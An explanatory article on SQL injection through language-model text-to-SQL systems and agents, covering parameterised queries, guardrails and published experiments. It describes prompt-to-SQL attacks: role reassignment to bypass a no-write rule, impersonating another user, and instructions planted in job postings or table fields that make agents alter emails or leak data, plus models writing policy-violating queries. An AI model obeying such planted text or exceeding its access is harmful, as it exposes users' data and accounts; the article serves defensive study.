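# SQL injection through queries built by language models, and how encoded input passes guardrails

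## What are SQL injection, text-to-SQL systems and guardrails?

SQL (Structured Query Language) is the language used to query and change most databases. SQL injection is an attack on programs that build SQL from their users' input. The attacker types something into a search box or login form, and the database executes part of it as a command. Descriptions of the attack date from the 1990s. In December 2025, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that such attacks peaked around 2010 and that the flaw is now rare in websites, after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults. It remains a concern in software more broadly. MITRE, the American non-profit that catalogues such flaws, ranked it second in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, up from third the year before.

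Many applications now use a language model to write SQL. In these text-to-SQL systems, a user types a question in ordinary language, the model turns it into a query, and the application runs that query on a live database. An attacker may be able to misuse such a system with a well-chosen sentence, without writing any SQL. Developers try to catch such sentences and their effects with guardrails, which are checks around the model that allow or block text.

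### How input becomes a command

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Suppose that a site on which people list their belongings has a table called `items`:

| owner | itemname |
|---|---|
| wiley | lamp |
| wiley | kettle |
| anna | camera |

This query fetches one of wiley's things:

```sql
SELECT * FROM items
WHERE owner = 'wiley' AND itemname = 'lamp';
```

`SELECT *` selects every column, `FROM` names the table, and `WHERE` sets a condition that the database tests on each row. Only the first row meets the condition. The quotation marks show where a value begins and ends, and the database reads everything outside them as SQL.

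The programmer cannot know in advance which item a visitor will look for, so a careless program builds the query by joining pieces of text. The textbook case comes from MITRE's *CWE-89*, the catalogue's entry on SQL injection. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + userName
        + "' AND itemname = '" + itemName + "'"
```

Here `userName` comes from the login and `itemName` from a search box. The database receives a single string that doesn't mark which characters the programmer wrote and which the visitor typed.

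Even an innocent visitor can break this. MITRE gives the surname O'Reilly as an example of harmless input that causes trouble: its apostrophe is also SQL's closing quotation mark, so the value ends after the O and the other letters land where the database expects SQL. The usual result is an error message. An attacker does the same thing on purpose, and follows the quotation mark with words that make sense as SQL. In the textbook case wiley adds an alternative condition that is always true, and the database ends up evaluating the equivalent of this:

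```sql
SELECT * FROM items
WHERE (owner = 'wiley' AND itemname = 'lamp') OR TRUE;
```

SQL evaluates `AND` before `OR`, so the owner check no longer restricts the results, and wiley sees anna's camera too. On servers that accept several statements at once, an attacker can use the same flaw to append a second statement that deletes the table's contents.

Before a database runs a query, its parser turns the query into a syntax tree, which represents the query's structure regardless of spacing, letter case and comments. The programmer intended a tree with two comparisons under one `AND`, but the visitor's text added another branch. In *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (2006), Su and Wassermann attributed the fault to this way of building queries, which treats inputs as isolated pieces of text and ignores the structure of the language they are inserted into.

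Filtering out dangerous characters is a poor defence against SQL injection. A program that strips apostrophes records O'Reilly under the wrong name, and MITRE describes deny-lists, which forbid certain inputs and permit all others, as "riddled with loopholes". Escaping, which marks special characters so that the database treats them as ordinary ones, works somewhat better. However, the *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, strongly discourages developers from relying on escaping because nobody can guarantee that it stops every injection.

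### Why parameters stop it

A parameterised query has a fixed structure before any input arrives. The same search, written this way, has numbered placeholders where the values will go:

```sql
SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = $1 AND itemname = $2;
```

The application sends this text first and the two values separately. PostgreSQL's manual page *PREPARE* explains that the database parses, analyses and rewrites the statement when the application prepares it. When the application later executes the statement, the database takes the values, plans how to fetch the rows and fetches them. The syntax tree is complete before the visitor's text arrives, and the SQL parser never reads that text, so a quotation mark in it cannot end a string in the statement. If wiley tries the trick from the textbook case, the database looks for an item whose name is exactly what he typed, and finds none. The values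 can affect the plan for fetching the rows, but not the structure of the statement.

Parameters can only stand for values. According to OWASP, table names, column names and sort directions cannot be parameters, and it advises developers to choose these from an allow-list in the program's code. Using parameters also requires someone to have written the query before the user enters anything.

### From a question to a query

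In a text-to-SQL system nobody has. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey of the field, describe the task as follows. The system receives a question *q* and a schema *S*, which is the list of the database's tables and their columns, and it should produce the query that is most probable given the two:

$$\hat{Q} = \arg\max_{Q} \Pr(Q \mid q, S)$$

Their example is the question "How many orders were placed in 2023?", asked of a table of orders. The system has to map "how many" to SQL's counting function and "in 2023" to a condition on the `year` column, which gives `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023`. Companies have a clear reason to want such systems. Dave and colleagues cite industry figures that about two in three people in the global workforce have access to business data tools, while only 21% feel confident using data. However, the formula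 has no term for who is asking or what that person may see.

Developers rarely build text-to-SQL systems from scratch. LangChain, an open-source framework for applications built around language models, provides the components. Its tutorial *Build a Question/Answering system over SQL data* shows every step in answering the question "How many employees are there?"

1. **The framework fills in a prompt template.** The template is a fixed text with blanks. It tells the model to write a correct query in the right dialect of SQL, to ask for no more than a set number of results and to use only the tables listed. The framework puts the schema into a blank called `{table_info}` and the user's question into one called `{input}`, then sends the whole text to the model.
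2. **The model writes SQL and the framework runs it.** Here the model returns `SELECT COUNT(*) as employee_count FROM Employee;`. The framework passes this to the database and gets back the number 8.
3. **The model turns the result into an answer.** The framework composes a second prompt from the question, the query and the result, and the model replies that there are 8 employees in total.

LangChain calls executing the query the most dangerous part of a text-to-SQL system. The basic version runs a query for any input, even "hello".

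A chain of this kind sends one query per question. An agent is more flexible: it works in a loop and can query the database as many times as necessary. In LangChain's current tutorial, the agent lists the tables, picks the relevant ones, reads their schemas, writes a query, has a model double-check it and runs it. If the database returns an error, the agent passes the message back to the model, which tries again. Table descriptions can also include stored data. In the older walkthrough's agent example, each table's schema came with the table's first three rows, including customers' names and email addresses, so the model received some of the database's contents before it wrote its query.

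How much harm a bad query can do depends largely on the database account that runs it. The framework connects to the database with credentials that the developer supplied, and the database checks the rights of that account. The chatbot user's identity makes no difference unless the developer has built the application to take it into account. In *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues gave the chatbot of their test application, a mock job marketplace, an account that could reach every table and run any type of statement. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), a later article for practitioners, notes that real assistants of this kind often hold broad credentials too. The older rule for web applications is least privilege, under which an account has only the rights that its task needs. OWASP gives the example of a login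 page, which only needs to read names and passwords, and a sign-up page, which needs to add new ones, so the two should use different accounts.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The term dates from 2022. The attack works because the application, in step 1 above, joins the developer's instructions and somebody else's words into a single prompt. David C explains that a language model enforces no security boundary between the two, because it only predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from the sequence of tokens before it.

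NIST (2025), the American standards institute, sorts prompt injection attacks by who carries them out. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user and types in the instructions. NIST lists running an attacker's SQL queries as one possible outcome. In indirect prompt injection, a third party, who may never open the application, alters something the model will read later, such as a web page, a document or a database record. The main user is often the victim. A jailbreak is a direct attack meant to get round the restrictions on what a model will produce.

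Both kinds of attack also work on databases. In the simplest direct attack that Pedro and colleagues describe, a user asks the chatbot in plain English to delete the table of users, the model writes the matching statement, and the framework runs it. In their indirect example, an attacker posts a vacancy on a job site and hides in its description an instruction to always answer that there are no jobs. When another visitor asks for the newest openings, the model writes a correct query, but the results include the hidden instruction, and the chatbot tells the visitor that there are no jobs.

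The Lisbon group calls such attacks prompt-to-SQL injection. The term covers prompt injection that leads to either a harmful query or a false answer drawn from poisoned database content, and the group's experiments produced both. In the job-site case, no check on the SQL would have found anything wrong, because the query was exactly what the visitor needed. The effect of an attack also depends on the system's design. In a chain that sends a single query, an instruction hidden in the results arrives too late to cause another query and can only distort the answer. An agent, however, may act on the instruction by sending a further query, including one that changes data.

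### Where guardrails can sit

A developer can try to stop an attack at five places along this pipeline. Three of them have guardrails in the strict sense, which are checks that allow or block text. The other two are the instructions in the prompt and the database's own permissions, which developers use for the same purpose.

| Place | When it acts | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the input | Before step 1 | The user's request |
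| Instructions in the prompt | Step 1 | What the model is willing to write |
| Check on the generated SQL | Step 2, before execution | The query |
| Database permissions | Step 2, during execution | What the account may do |
| Check on the results | Between steps 2 and 3 | The rows that the model will read |

An input filter checks only the user's request. If it uses a deny-list of suspicious phrases, David C warns, an attacker has endless ways to reword the request. Encoding, which rewrites the characters of a text while leaving its meaning recoverable, adds more. The filter also doesn't check instructions already stored in a database table.

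Instructions in the prompt take almost no effort to add. The system prompt for LangChain's example agent includes "DO NOT make any DML statements", meaning statements that change data. This is a request to the model, and no other part of the system enforces it. The user's text goes into the same prompt and may contain instructions to do the opposite.

Once the model has written its query, a program can examine it much more easily than it could examine English. SQL has a grammar, so a parser can extract the syntax tree and let through only statements that read data, as Pedro and colleagues propose. They also describe a program that rewrites a query so that it runs only on the rows belonging to the current user. With LangChain, developers can instead pause the application until a person approves the query. LangChain's automatic query checker uses a model to look for common mistakes, such as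 mismatched data types or the wrong columns in a join, but the model's instructions do not cover attacks.

A check on the query's results is meant to catch indirect injection. Pedro and colleagues use a second model that reads the rows before the main model does and halts the process if it finds something that looks like an instruction. They concede that this second model can make mistakes and that an attacker can target it too. The check runs after the query, so it cannot undo a deletion.

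Commercial toolkits classify guardrails in a similar way. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, documentation for the company's NeMo Guardrails library, lists input rails, retrieval rails for retrieved documents, dialog rails for conversation flow, execution rails for calls to outside tools and their results, and output rails for the final response. Input and output rails are the most common. In a text-to-SQL system, the database call is a tool call, so a developer who installs only input and output rails checks the question and the final answer but not the query.

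The database applies its permissions to every query, however the request was worded. An account without the right to delete cannot delete, even if someone tricks the model into writing a delete query. But if a read-only account can see the whole customer table, anyone who gets the model to query that table can read all of it. To limit this, OWASP suggests using views, which are stored queries that expose only part of a table, and giving the account rights to the view but not to the underlying table.

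## Why does a model that builds queries bring injection back?

Developers connect language models to databases in two ways, and parameterised queries prevent injection only in the first. In a value design, a programmer writes the query in advance, and the model only picks out values from the user's sentence, such as a name, a date or a price limit. In a statement design, such as a text-to-SQL system, the model writes the whole query.

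Suppose the site where people list their belongings adds a chatbot, and wiley asks it, "Have I listed The Handmaid's Tale?" The request is harmless, but the title contains an apostrophe.

### When the model supplies only values

In a value design, the application asks the model which item wiley means, and the model returns the title. Ordinary code takes wiley's name from his login and, if the programmer was careless, joins the two pieces of text into a query. The apostrophe in the title ends the value too early, as it did with the surname O'Reilly, and the database returns an error. The same title typed into a search box would cause the same error. An attacker can also use the flaw for classic SQL injection, by getting the model to return a value that contains a quotation mark and some SQL.

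The flaw can turn up in code that has little to do with the chatbot's task. Snyk's *LLM Weaponized via Prompt Injection to Generate SQL Injection Payloads* describes a bank chatbot that only gives financial advice. The application logs each reply for the bank's auditors by joining the customer's ID, the time and the reply into an `INSERT` statement. Snyk, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, got GPT-3.5 to write a reply containing SQL that would delete the table of users. This took three attempts because the model worded its answer differently each time. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but any model that quotes SQL to a customer could trigger the same flaw.

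Parameters fix both programs, whatever characters the model returns. In *Defining Code-injection Attacks* (2012), Ray and Ligatti proved for a simplified version of SQL that if a program always copies an untrusted input unchanged into its queries, some input will inject code. An attacker would still have to get the model to produce that input, so without parameters the program's safety would depend on how the model behaves.

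Some requests need more than a value. If wiley asks the chatbot to sort his things by name, the model has to supply a column, and parameters cannot stand for columns. Dennis, Dehaan and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Analysis of GitHub and CVEs to Determine Prevalence of SQL Concatenations* (2024), knew of no public implementation that accepts table or column names as parameters. They read all 1,775 public vulnerability reports of SQL injection from 2022 and found that 153 (8.6%) involved such names. A careful value design therefore checks names against an allow-list. For example, in the data platform documented in Starburst's *Parameterized query tools usage examples*, the developer defines the query and its tables in advance, some parameters accept only listed values, and the software validates column names before it uses them.

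### When the model writes the statement

In a statement design, the application gives the model the schema, wiley's name and his question, and the model writes this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM items
WHERE owner = 'wiley' AND itemname = 'The Handmaid''s Tale';
```

The doubled apostrophe is SQL's notation for an apostrophe inside a value. The query is correct and almost the same as the one a programmer would have written. But if wiley next asks how many things he has listed, the model has to use the counting function, and if he asks which of them other people have listed too, it has to compare rows of the table. Each question needs a different syntax tree. Companies want this flexibility. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) points out that developers who restrict an agent to predefined queries must predict all the data that its future tasks will need.

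Parameters work because a programmer fixes the query's structure before the untrusted text arrives. In a statement design, the untrusted text arrives first and legitimately decides the structure. A developer could tell the model to write placeholders and return the values separately, which would help if the model forgot to double an apostrophe. However, the user's request would already have shaped the statement that the database prepares. If wiley asked the chatbot to delete the table and the model complied, the database would prepare a statement that deletes the table.

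Published advice often misses this. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* recommends parameterised queries for all database operations that involve a model's output. The same page describes a user asking a chat feature for a query to delete every table, and warns that the tables will be lost if nothing checks the query. Such a query contains no values, so there is nothing to parameterise. In their survey of November 2026, Dave and colleagues also list parameterised queries as a countermeasure to malicious generated SQL, alongside read-only execution and output validation, without separating the two designs. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) do separate them in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, writing that prepared statements (the database feature behind parameterised queries) remain necessary for values that users control but are insufficient when the model generates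 the structure.

The older theory of SQL injection doesn't fit the statement design either. Su and Wassermann modelled a web application as a function that builds a query from constant strings, which the programmer wrote, and inputs, which may pass through filters. A query counts as an attack if it parses correctly but one of the inputs doesn't form a complete, permitted unit of the syntax tree. In the textbook case, wiley's input closes a value and adds a condition, so it isn't a single unit. Under this definition, the constant strings are the record of what the programmer intended. A query from a model has no constant strings, so it can't be compared with such a record. Su and Wassermann also assumed that a web application doesn't simply let users interact with the database however they like, but a text-to-SQL system comes close to doing that.

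Ray and Ligatti's theory comes closer. They divide a query's symbols into values and code, where code includes keywords, operators and the names of columns. They then define a class of attack that they call code interference. An application *A* with trusted input *T* is free of it only if every pair of untrusted inputs *U* and *U′* leads to queries with the same code symbols:

$$\mathrm{code}(A(T, U)) = \mathrm{code}(A(T, U'))$$

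A program with one parameterised query meets this condition because its users can change only the values. A text-to-SQL system could meet it only by using the same query for every question and changing only the values. Ray and Ligatti recognised that interference can be harmless and that programmers may even want it. In one of their examples, a bank page adds a multiplication to its query when the customer asks for a balance in another currency. They also mention phpMyAdmin, which lets remote users enter SQL for another system to run. Because almost every useful answer from a text-to-SQL system involves interference, checking for it can't separate attacks from ordinary questions.

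### Why developers trust what a model returns

Web developers have learned to distrust form fields, but many run SQL from a model without the same care. Auth0, a company that provides login services, argues that developers treat the model as a trusted part of the application, "like a library or a microservice". The mistake is easy to make because form input comes straight from a stranger's browser, while a model's reply comes from a service the developer chose and instructed, as the return value of a function in the developer's own code. In Snyk's bank example, the developer trusts the reply, along with the customer's ID and the time. But the application produces the ID and the time itself, whereas the reply depends on what the customer typed.

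Software tools can make the same mistake. Taint tracking, a common way to find injection flaws, marks untrusted text where it enters a program and follows the mark as the program copies the text. Ray and Ligatti's main definition of injection uses such marks, which survive copying but not calculation. If a program adds 1 to a user's 1 and puts the result into a query, the 2 carries no mark. A model calculates its output one token at a time, so a tool that follows only copying would treat the output as clean, even if the model repeated the attacker's words exactly. Ray and Ligatti also describe a broader version, in which the mark survives any operation on the data. By that standard, everything a model writes after reading untrusted text is untrusted, even if the text came from a stored record that a stranger could edit.

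OWASP's guidance on model output similarly tells developers to treat the model as they would any other user. In a value design, they can do this by passing the model's output as a parameter. This is harder in a statement design, because the output is the command and the product works only if the application runs it.

### A harmful query can be perfectly valid

Suppose that the site lets people see only their own belongings, and wiley asks the chatbot what anna has listed. The model may write:

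```sql
SELECT itemname FROM items WHERE owner = 'anna';
```

This query has the same syntax tree as the query for wiley's own things and differs only in the name. It contains no stray quotation mark, extra condition or second statement, and the sentence that produced it needn't contain any trick. The query is harmful because wiley isn't authorised to access these rows. If Anna asked the same question, the same query would do no harm.

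In *Command Injections*, lecture notes from the University of Ottawa, Jourdan calls this kind of attack command modification. The attacker turns a legitimate command into an illegitimate one without inserting any new instructions, for example by making an existing `SELECT` read different records. Jourdan argues that a purely syntactic defence is unsuitable here, because the attacker abuses the meaning of the application's commands and only an analysis of the application's inner workings will reveal the flaw. A statement design fits well with another case he describes, in which an application lets users control an interpreter on purpose. He notes that their input is then not an injection flaw, although it may still be a security vulnerability.

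Value designs can have the same fault. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recount a publicly reported case in which a shop's chatbot took an order number from the customer's message and passed it to a lookup function, which never checked whether the customer owned the order. The order numbers were predictable, so an outsider could try them in turn and collect other customers' email addresses and shipping details. A parameterised query would have returned the same rows, since each order number was a valid value. OWASP similarly warns, in its advice on ordinary SQL injection, that an attacker can replace a permitted value with one that the application is allowed to use but the attacker is not.

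Models also write unauthorised queries when nobody is attacking them. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, give the example of a sales analyst who asks which departments have the highest average sales revenue per employee. The obvious query joins the sales table to the employee table, but the analyst's role doesn't allow access to employees' identifiers or departments. The query is valid and answers the question, yet it breaks the company's rules. Fei and colleagues define a role's policy Π as a set of permissions, each of which names a table, a column and an operation. A query *Q* is allowed for a role *r* only if the policy covers every permission that the query uses:

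$$\mathrm{Perm}(Q) \subseteq \Pi_r$$

A parser can work out the left side from the query, but the right side depends on who is asking.

To measure how well models respect such policies, Fei and colleagues added roles to three existing text-to-SQL benchmarks, which gave 21,502 combinations of question and role across 53 databases. The prompt included the role's policy, and the model had to either refuse or write a query that complied with it. The questions came from the original benchmarks, so they were ordinary requests for data or, in LiveSQLBench, sometimes for changes to it. This table gives the share of all cases in which four of the models, all from 2025 or earlier, wrote a query that they should not have written:

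| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| Snowflake-R1-7B | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

The benchmarks get harder from left to right, and violations also became more common as the questions required more joins between tables. Snowflake-R1-7B, a model specialised in SQL, wrote correct queries more often than the general model it was built on, but followed the policy no more often. Sometimes a model applied the rules correctly in its reasoning and then wrote the forbidden query anyway. Newer models may do better, but even a low violation rate matters when an attacker can keep trying.

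Fei and colleagues conclude that the database should keep enforcing permissions itself. Their main benchmark covers permissions on columns and operations. Such permissions would not stop wiley from reading anna's rows, because he is allowed to read the same columns in his own. The benchmark also does not cover inference. Someone who isn't allowed to see salaries can often estimate them from hourly wages and hours worked, using only queries that comply with the policy.

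### Is the fault in the model or in the application?

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre argues that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect the same kind of fix. A database carries out instructions, but it only stores data or uses it in a query. Parameterised queries enforce this distinction, which removes the cause of SQL injection. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, so a recruiter's system may obey hidden text in a CV that tells it to approve the candidate. Researchers have tried training models to prioritise the developer's instructions and marking which parts of a prompt are data. David C objects that these methods impose this distinction on a technology that lacks it. In his judgement, prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

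David C proposes thinking of the model as a confused deputy instead. This is an older term for a program that a user tricks into using rights the user doesn't have. If the chatbot's database account can read everyone's belongings and wiley can read only his own, the chatbot is the deputy. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to assume that an attacker can do whatever the model's tools allow, to limit those tools with ordinary code, and to consider not using a model if the remaining risk is too high.

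Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian focus on the application. They study what they call LLM-mediated web attacks, in which an attacker's input passes through a model to a component that attackers were already known to target, such as a database, a web page or a command line. In their view, the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that trusts its output, rather than creating the weakness itself. They agree that a model with tools can act as a confused deputy, but they look for the flaw in the component that accepts the model's requests.

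Their experiment didn't involve SQL, but it separates the application's insecurity from the model's willingness to comply. They built a concert-ticket assistant whose model could ask the server to fetch any web address, with no check on the address. In April 2026 they ran four direct attacks ten times each on seven models, trying to make the assistant reach private administrative pages. Llama 3.3 70B complied in all 40 trials, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The application was equally insecure with every model, so the choice of model affected only how likely an attack was to succeed.

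Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian then put a list of permitted addresses into the prompt, which stopped all the direct attacks. They also tested an instruction hidden in a concert review. With the list in place, this attack fell from five successes in ten trials to none against GPT-oss 120B, but rose from six to ten against Llama. The ten trials took place in a single conversation, so they were not independent and the exact counts mean little, but the Llama result still shows that a rule in the prompt can fail completely.

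One can compare the two accounts by imagining a text box in place of the model. In a value design, the application would still work and would still have the same flaw. If the application joined the text into the query unsafely, a user could inject SQL, and if it didn't check ownership, a user could fetch a stranger's order. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's account fits this case, and so does the comparison with SQL injection, because programmers can fix the flaw without changing the model.

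In a statement design, the replacement for the model would be a box in which strangers type SQL for a privileged account to run. Hardly any company would publish that, but many have built something close to it because the model seems to separate strangers from the database. David C's account fits better here. The account's excessive rights are an existing weakness, as Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian would say, but the model gives outsiders a way to use them that no query parameter can block. The word "confused" suits an attack in which the model obeys an instruction hidden in a job advert, because the model has mistaken data for a command. It is less apt when the model shows wiley what anna has listed, since the model has interpreted his request correctly. Even a model that could never be confused would need information about what he is allowed to see.

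Some agents combine the two designs. Programmers write several queries in advance, and the model decides which one to run and with what values. Summers and colleagues describe a merchant who puts an instruction to delete the users table in a product description, which an agent later reads while summarising products. An agent with only prewritten queries can't carry out this instruction if none of them deletes tables. But if one of them cancels an order, a different hidden instruction could make the agent run it. Passing the order number as a parameter wouldn't prevent this, because parameters only stop a value from changing the query itself.

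## How do malicious requests become queries, and how often have they succeeded?

*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) reported the first systematic experiment on prompt-to-SQL injection. The researchers attacked a job marketplace they had built for the experiment. Its database had one table of users' names, email addresses and phone numbers and another of job postings. A LangChain chatbot answered questions about both, using GPT-3.5 and a database account with unlimited rights. The researchers later added a second framework and five existing applications to the study for ICSE 2025, a software engineering conference.

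The imagined attacker has only a web browser and can write to the chatbot and fill in the site's forms, but has never seen the program or the database schema. The attacker therefore starts by asking about the database, such as which tables exist and what columns they have. The model can answer because it needs the schema to write queries, and neither of the two frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, had any measure to stop it from telling users. The attacker then chooses a target query and uses the chatbot's replies to keep rewording the request until the model writes that query.

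### Direct attacks

Three of the seven attacks were direct requests to a chatbot using LangChain's default prompt. The attacker sent it a finished SQL statement that deletes the users table, asked it in plain English to change another user's phone number, and asked it for everything in the users table. Each time, the model wrote the query and the framework ran it. The default prompt had no rules about who was asking, though it did tell the model to query only the columns needed for the answer, never all of them. When the attacker asked for everything, the answer needed every column, so the model listed them all by name.

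Pedro and colleagues then added their own rules, including one that prohibited any statement that modifies the database. A direct request to ignore the instructions and delete the table failed, but the attack worked when the attacker also gave the model a new role as a database assistant that may run anything.

Another rule required queries to return only the current user's rows, and the application put that user's ID into the prompt. The rule stopped some attacks but failed when the attacker claimed to be a different user and asked for that user's email address.

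### Indirect attacks

The other two attacks went through the job postings. One was the earlier job-site example, in which an instruction hidden in a posting makes the chatbot falsely tell other visitors that there are no jobs. The site correctly stores such a posting as a value, so no classic injection takes place.

The more harmful attack works only on an agent, because an agent can send further queries after reading the posting. When a user's ordinary question retrieved the posting, the hidden text made the agent replace the user's email address with the attacker's. The agent then ran a second query to answer the user's question, so the reply looked normal. With the address changed, the attacker could request a password reset and take over the account.

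Pedro and colleagues ran each attack 20 times on GPT-3.5. A rate of 1.0 means that every run succeeded:

| Attack | Rules added to the prompt | Chain | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | No | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Change a record | No | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Read a whole table | No | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Change data despite a rule | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Read another user's data despite a rule | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
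| Plant a false answer | Yes | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Plant an instruction that triggers further queries | Yes | Not possible | 1.0 |

When the false answer failed against the agent, the chatbot either left the attacker's posting out of its reply or listed it among the other jobs. The 2023 version of the experiment used an older release of LangChain and 30 runs per attack, and produced the same rates.

These rates measure how reliably a working prompt works again. The team selected the seven examples from many attempts and set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, so the 20 runs were nearly identical. A better guide to the attacker's effort is a set of 361 prompts that hired security analysts wrote against the same site and that the team later used to train an automated attack tool. Of these, 75 (21%) achieved one of the four attacks on a prompt with added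 rules. That rate is still high enough for an attacker who can retry freely.

### Other models and existing applications

The team repeated the attacks on seven models, including GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. Five of the seven could run both the chain and the agent reliably, and the two direct attacks on the added rules and the false answer all worked on those five. The attack on the victim's email address worked completely on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna, an open model. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 also changed the address, but then mentioned the change in their answer or repeated the update endlessly. The other two models, Guanaco and Tulu, made too many mistakes to run as agents, but the direct attacks worked on both as chains.

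For this comparison, Pedro and colleagues adapted the wording to each model and recorded only whether an attack could succeed, not how often. GPT-4 needed complicated prompts, but these tended to confuse the other models, where simpler prompts worked. The researchers attribute the partial failures on PaLM 2 and Llama 2 to this confusion, not to the models detecting the attack. A low success rate can therefore mean that a model is safe or that it is bad at following instructions.

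Next, the team downloaded five open-source applications from GitHub and installed them on its own machines. Two outside security analysts had up to three hours each per application. In this table, "yes" means that they succeeded with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, except for dataherald, which worked properly only with GPT-4:

| Application | Direct request that changes data | Planted false answer | Planted instruction that changes data |
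|---|---|---|---|
| dataherald | Blocked by code | Yes | Blocked by code |
| streamlit_agent-sql_db | Yes | Yes | GPT-4 only |
| streamlit_agent-mrkl | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| qabot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Na2SQL | Yes | Yes | Not possible, one query per question |

The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 possible combinations of application, model and attack. In the remaining one, the application sometimes stopped with an error unrelated to the prompt, but the attack also failed every time the application did run. The planted instructions that change data took the most work, partly because some applications cut off query results after a certain number of characters. None of the five applications had a rule about which user may see which data, so there was no restriction to bypass by claiming another identity.

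### Why the rules in the prompt failed

When the attacker claimed to be someone else, the prompt contained two statements about who was asking, one that the application had taken from the login and one that the attacker had typed. The model received both as text, and nothing in the text showed which was true. This problem doesn't arise in a database, which identifies the account from the connection rather than the query.

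The rule against changing data had a similar weakness. The developer has to write it before knowing what users will type, and an attacker can then keep adjusting their input based on how the model responds. Pedro and colleagues accept that longer and stricter prompts may resist attacks better than theirs did, but they know of no way to write a prompt that provably withstands every input.

The application dataherald enforces the same rule in code. It blocks any statement that writes to the database, whatever led the model to produce it, so neither attack that changes data was possible. The attack that plants a false answer still worked because it needs only an ordinary read query.

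Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, object that the Lisbon experiments used no access controls, an obvious safeguard that would have prevented many of the attacks. They built a system in which the agent that writes SQL has only the rights of the user it is serving, so an outsider who asks it for private data gets nothing, however the request is worded. But the outsider can plant an instruction in a public table. When a user with more rights asks a routine question that touches this table, the agent reads the instruction and fetches the private data with that user's rights, and a second agent emails the data to the attacker. At least one version of this attack worked on four of the five models they tested, and none worked on the fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.

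### Data agents in 2026

Text-to-SQL systems have meanwhile grown into data agents, which also run Python code, read uploaded files and write reports over many steps. In June 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, examined six of them: the open-source systems DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA, and two commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and the conversational agent of Google's BigQuery. They describe eight vulnerabilities:

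| Vulnerability | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Implicit trust bias | Two sources conflict, and the agent picks one without any rule about which takes precedence |
| No verification of sources | The agent treats planted text in the data as authentic |
| Uncontrolled query cost | A permitted query uses up the database's resources |
| Inconsistency between engines | SQL and Python give different results, and the agent keeps trying to reconcile them |
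| Unbounded query chains | The agent goes on sending cheap queries without a stopping rule |
| Policy forgetting | In a long session, results crowd the security rules out of the model's limited context |
| Over-privileged connection | The agent's account can read more than the user may see |
| No control over combined results | Permitted queries together reveal protected data |

Wang and colleagues turned these into 14 attack techniques. For each technique, a model generated 25 payloads (attack texts) from five templates and five databases, using the real names of tables and columns. The researchers did not change the 350 payloads once testing began. Five systems ran the full set, and BigQuery, which supports only SQL, ran 275. The researchers then ran the full set again on DB-GPT with each of three other base models, bringing the total to 3,075 tests.

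Their query injection technique plants SQL in a field that outsiders can write to, such as a table cell or a column comment. The agent reads the field during some other task and builds the planted SQL into its next query. This resembles an old form of SQL injection in which a program stores an attacker's text safely and later copies it into a statement. The table gives the success rates for this technique and for five others that bear on the database:

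| System and base model | Query injection | Policy forgetting | Forged access rights | Combined queries, planned by attacker | Combined queries, planned by agent | Costly query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks Genie Code | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 24% |
| BigQuery | 24% | 24% | 0% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| DB-GPT, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 12% | 0% | 16% | 8% | 8% |
| DB-GPT, GPT-5.2 | 48% | 12% | 16% | 28% | 8% | 12% |
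| DB-GPT, Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 28% | 4% | 32% | 4% | 24% |
| DB-GPT, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24% | 44% | 24% | 44% | 40% | 32% |
| Range of the four open-source systems | 0–48% | 0–64% | 24–56% | 8–44% | 20–40% | 4–60% |

Each percentage is based on 25 payloads, so 48% means twelve successes and 24% means six. An attack that succeeds one time in ten would still fail in all 25 independent trials about 7% of the time, so a result of zero does not show that a technique never works. Wang and colleagues counted any unauthorised effect as a success, even one confined to a single reply, for query injection, forged access rights and the other techniques that aim at unauthorised actions. A rate of 48% therefore does not mean that the agent damaged or leaked the database in about half of the tests.

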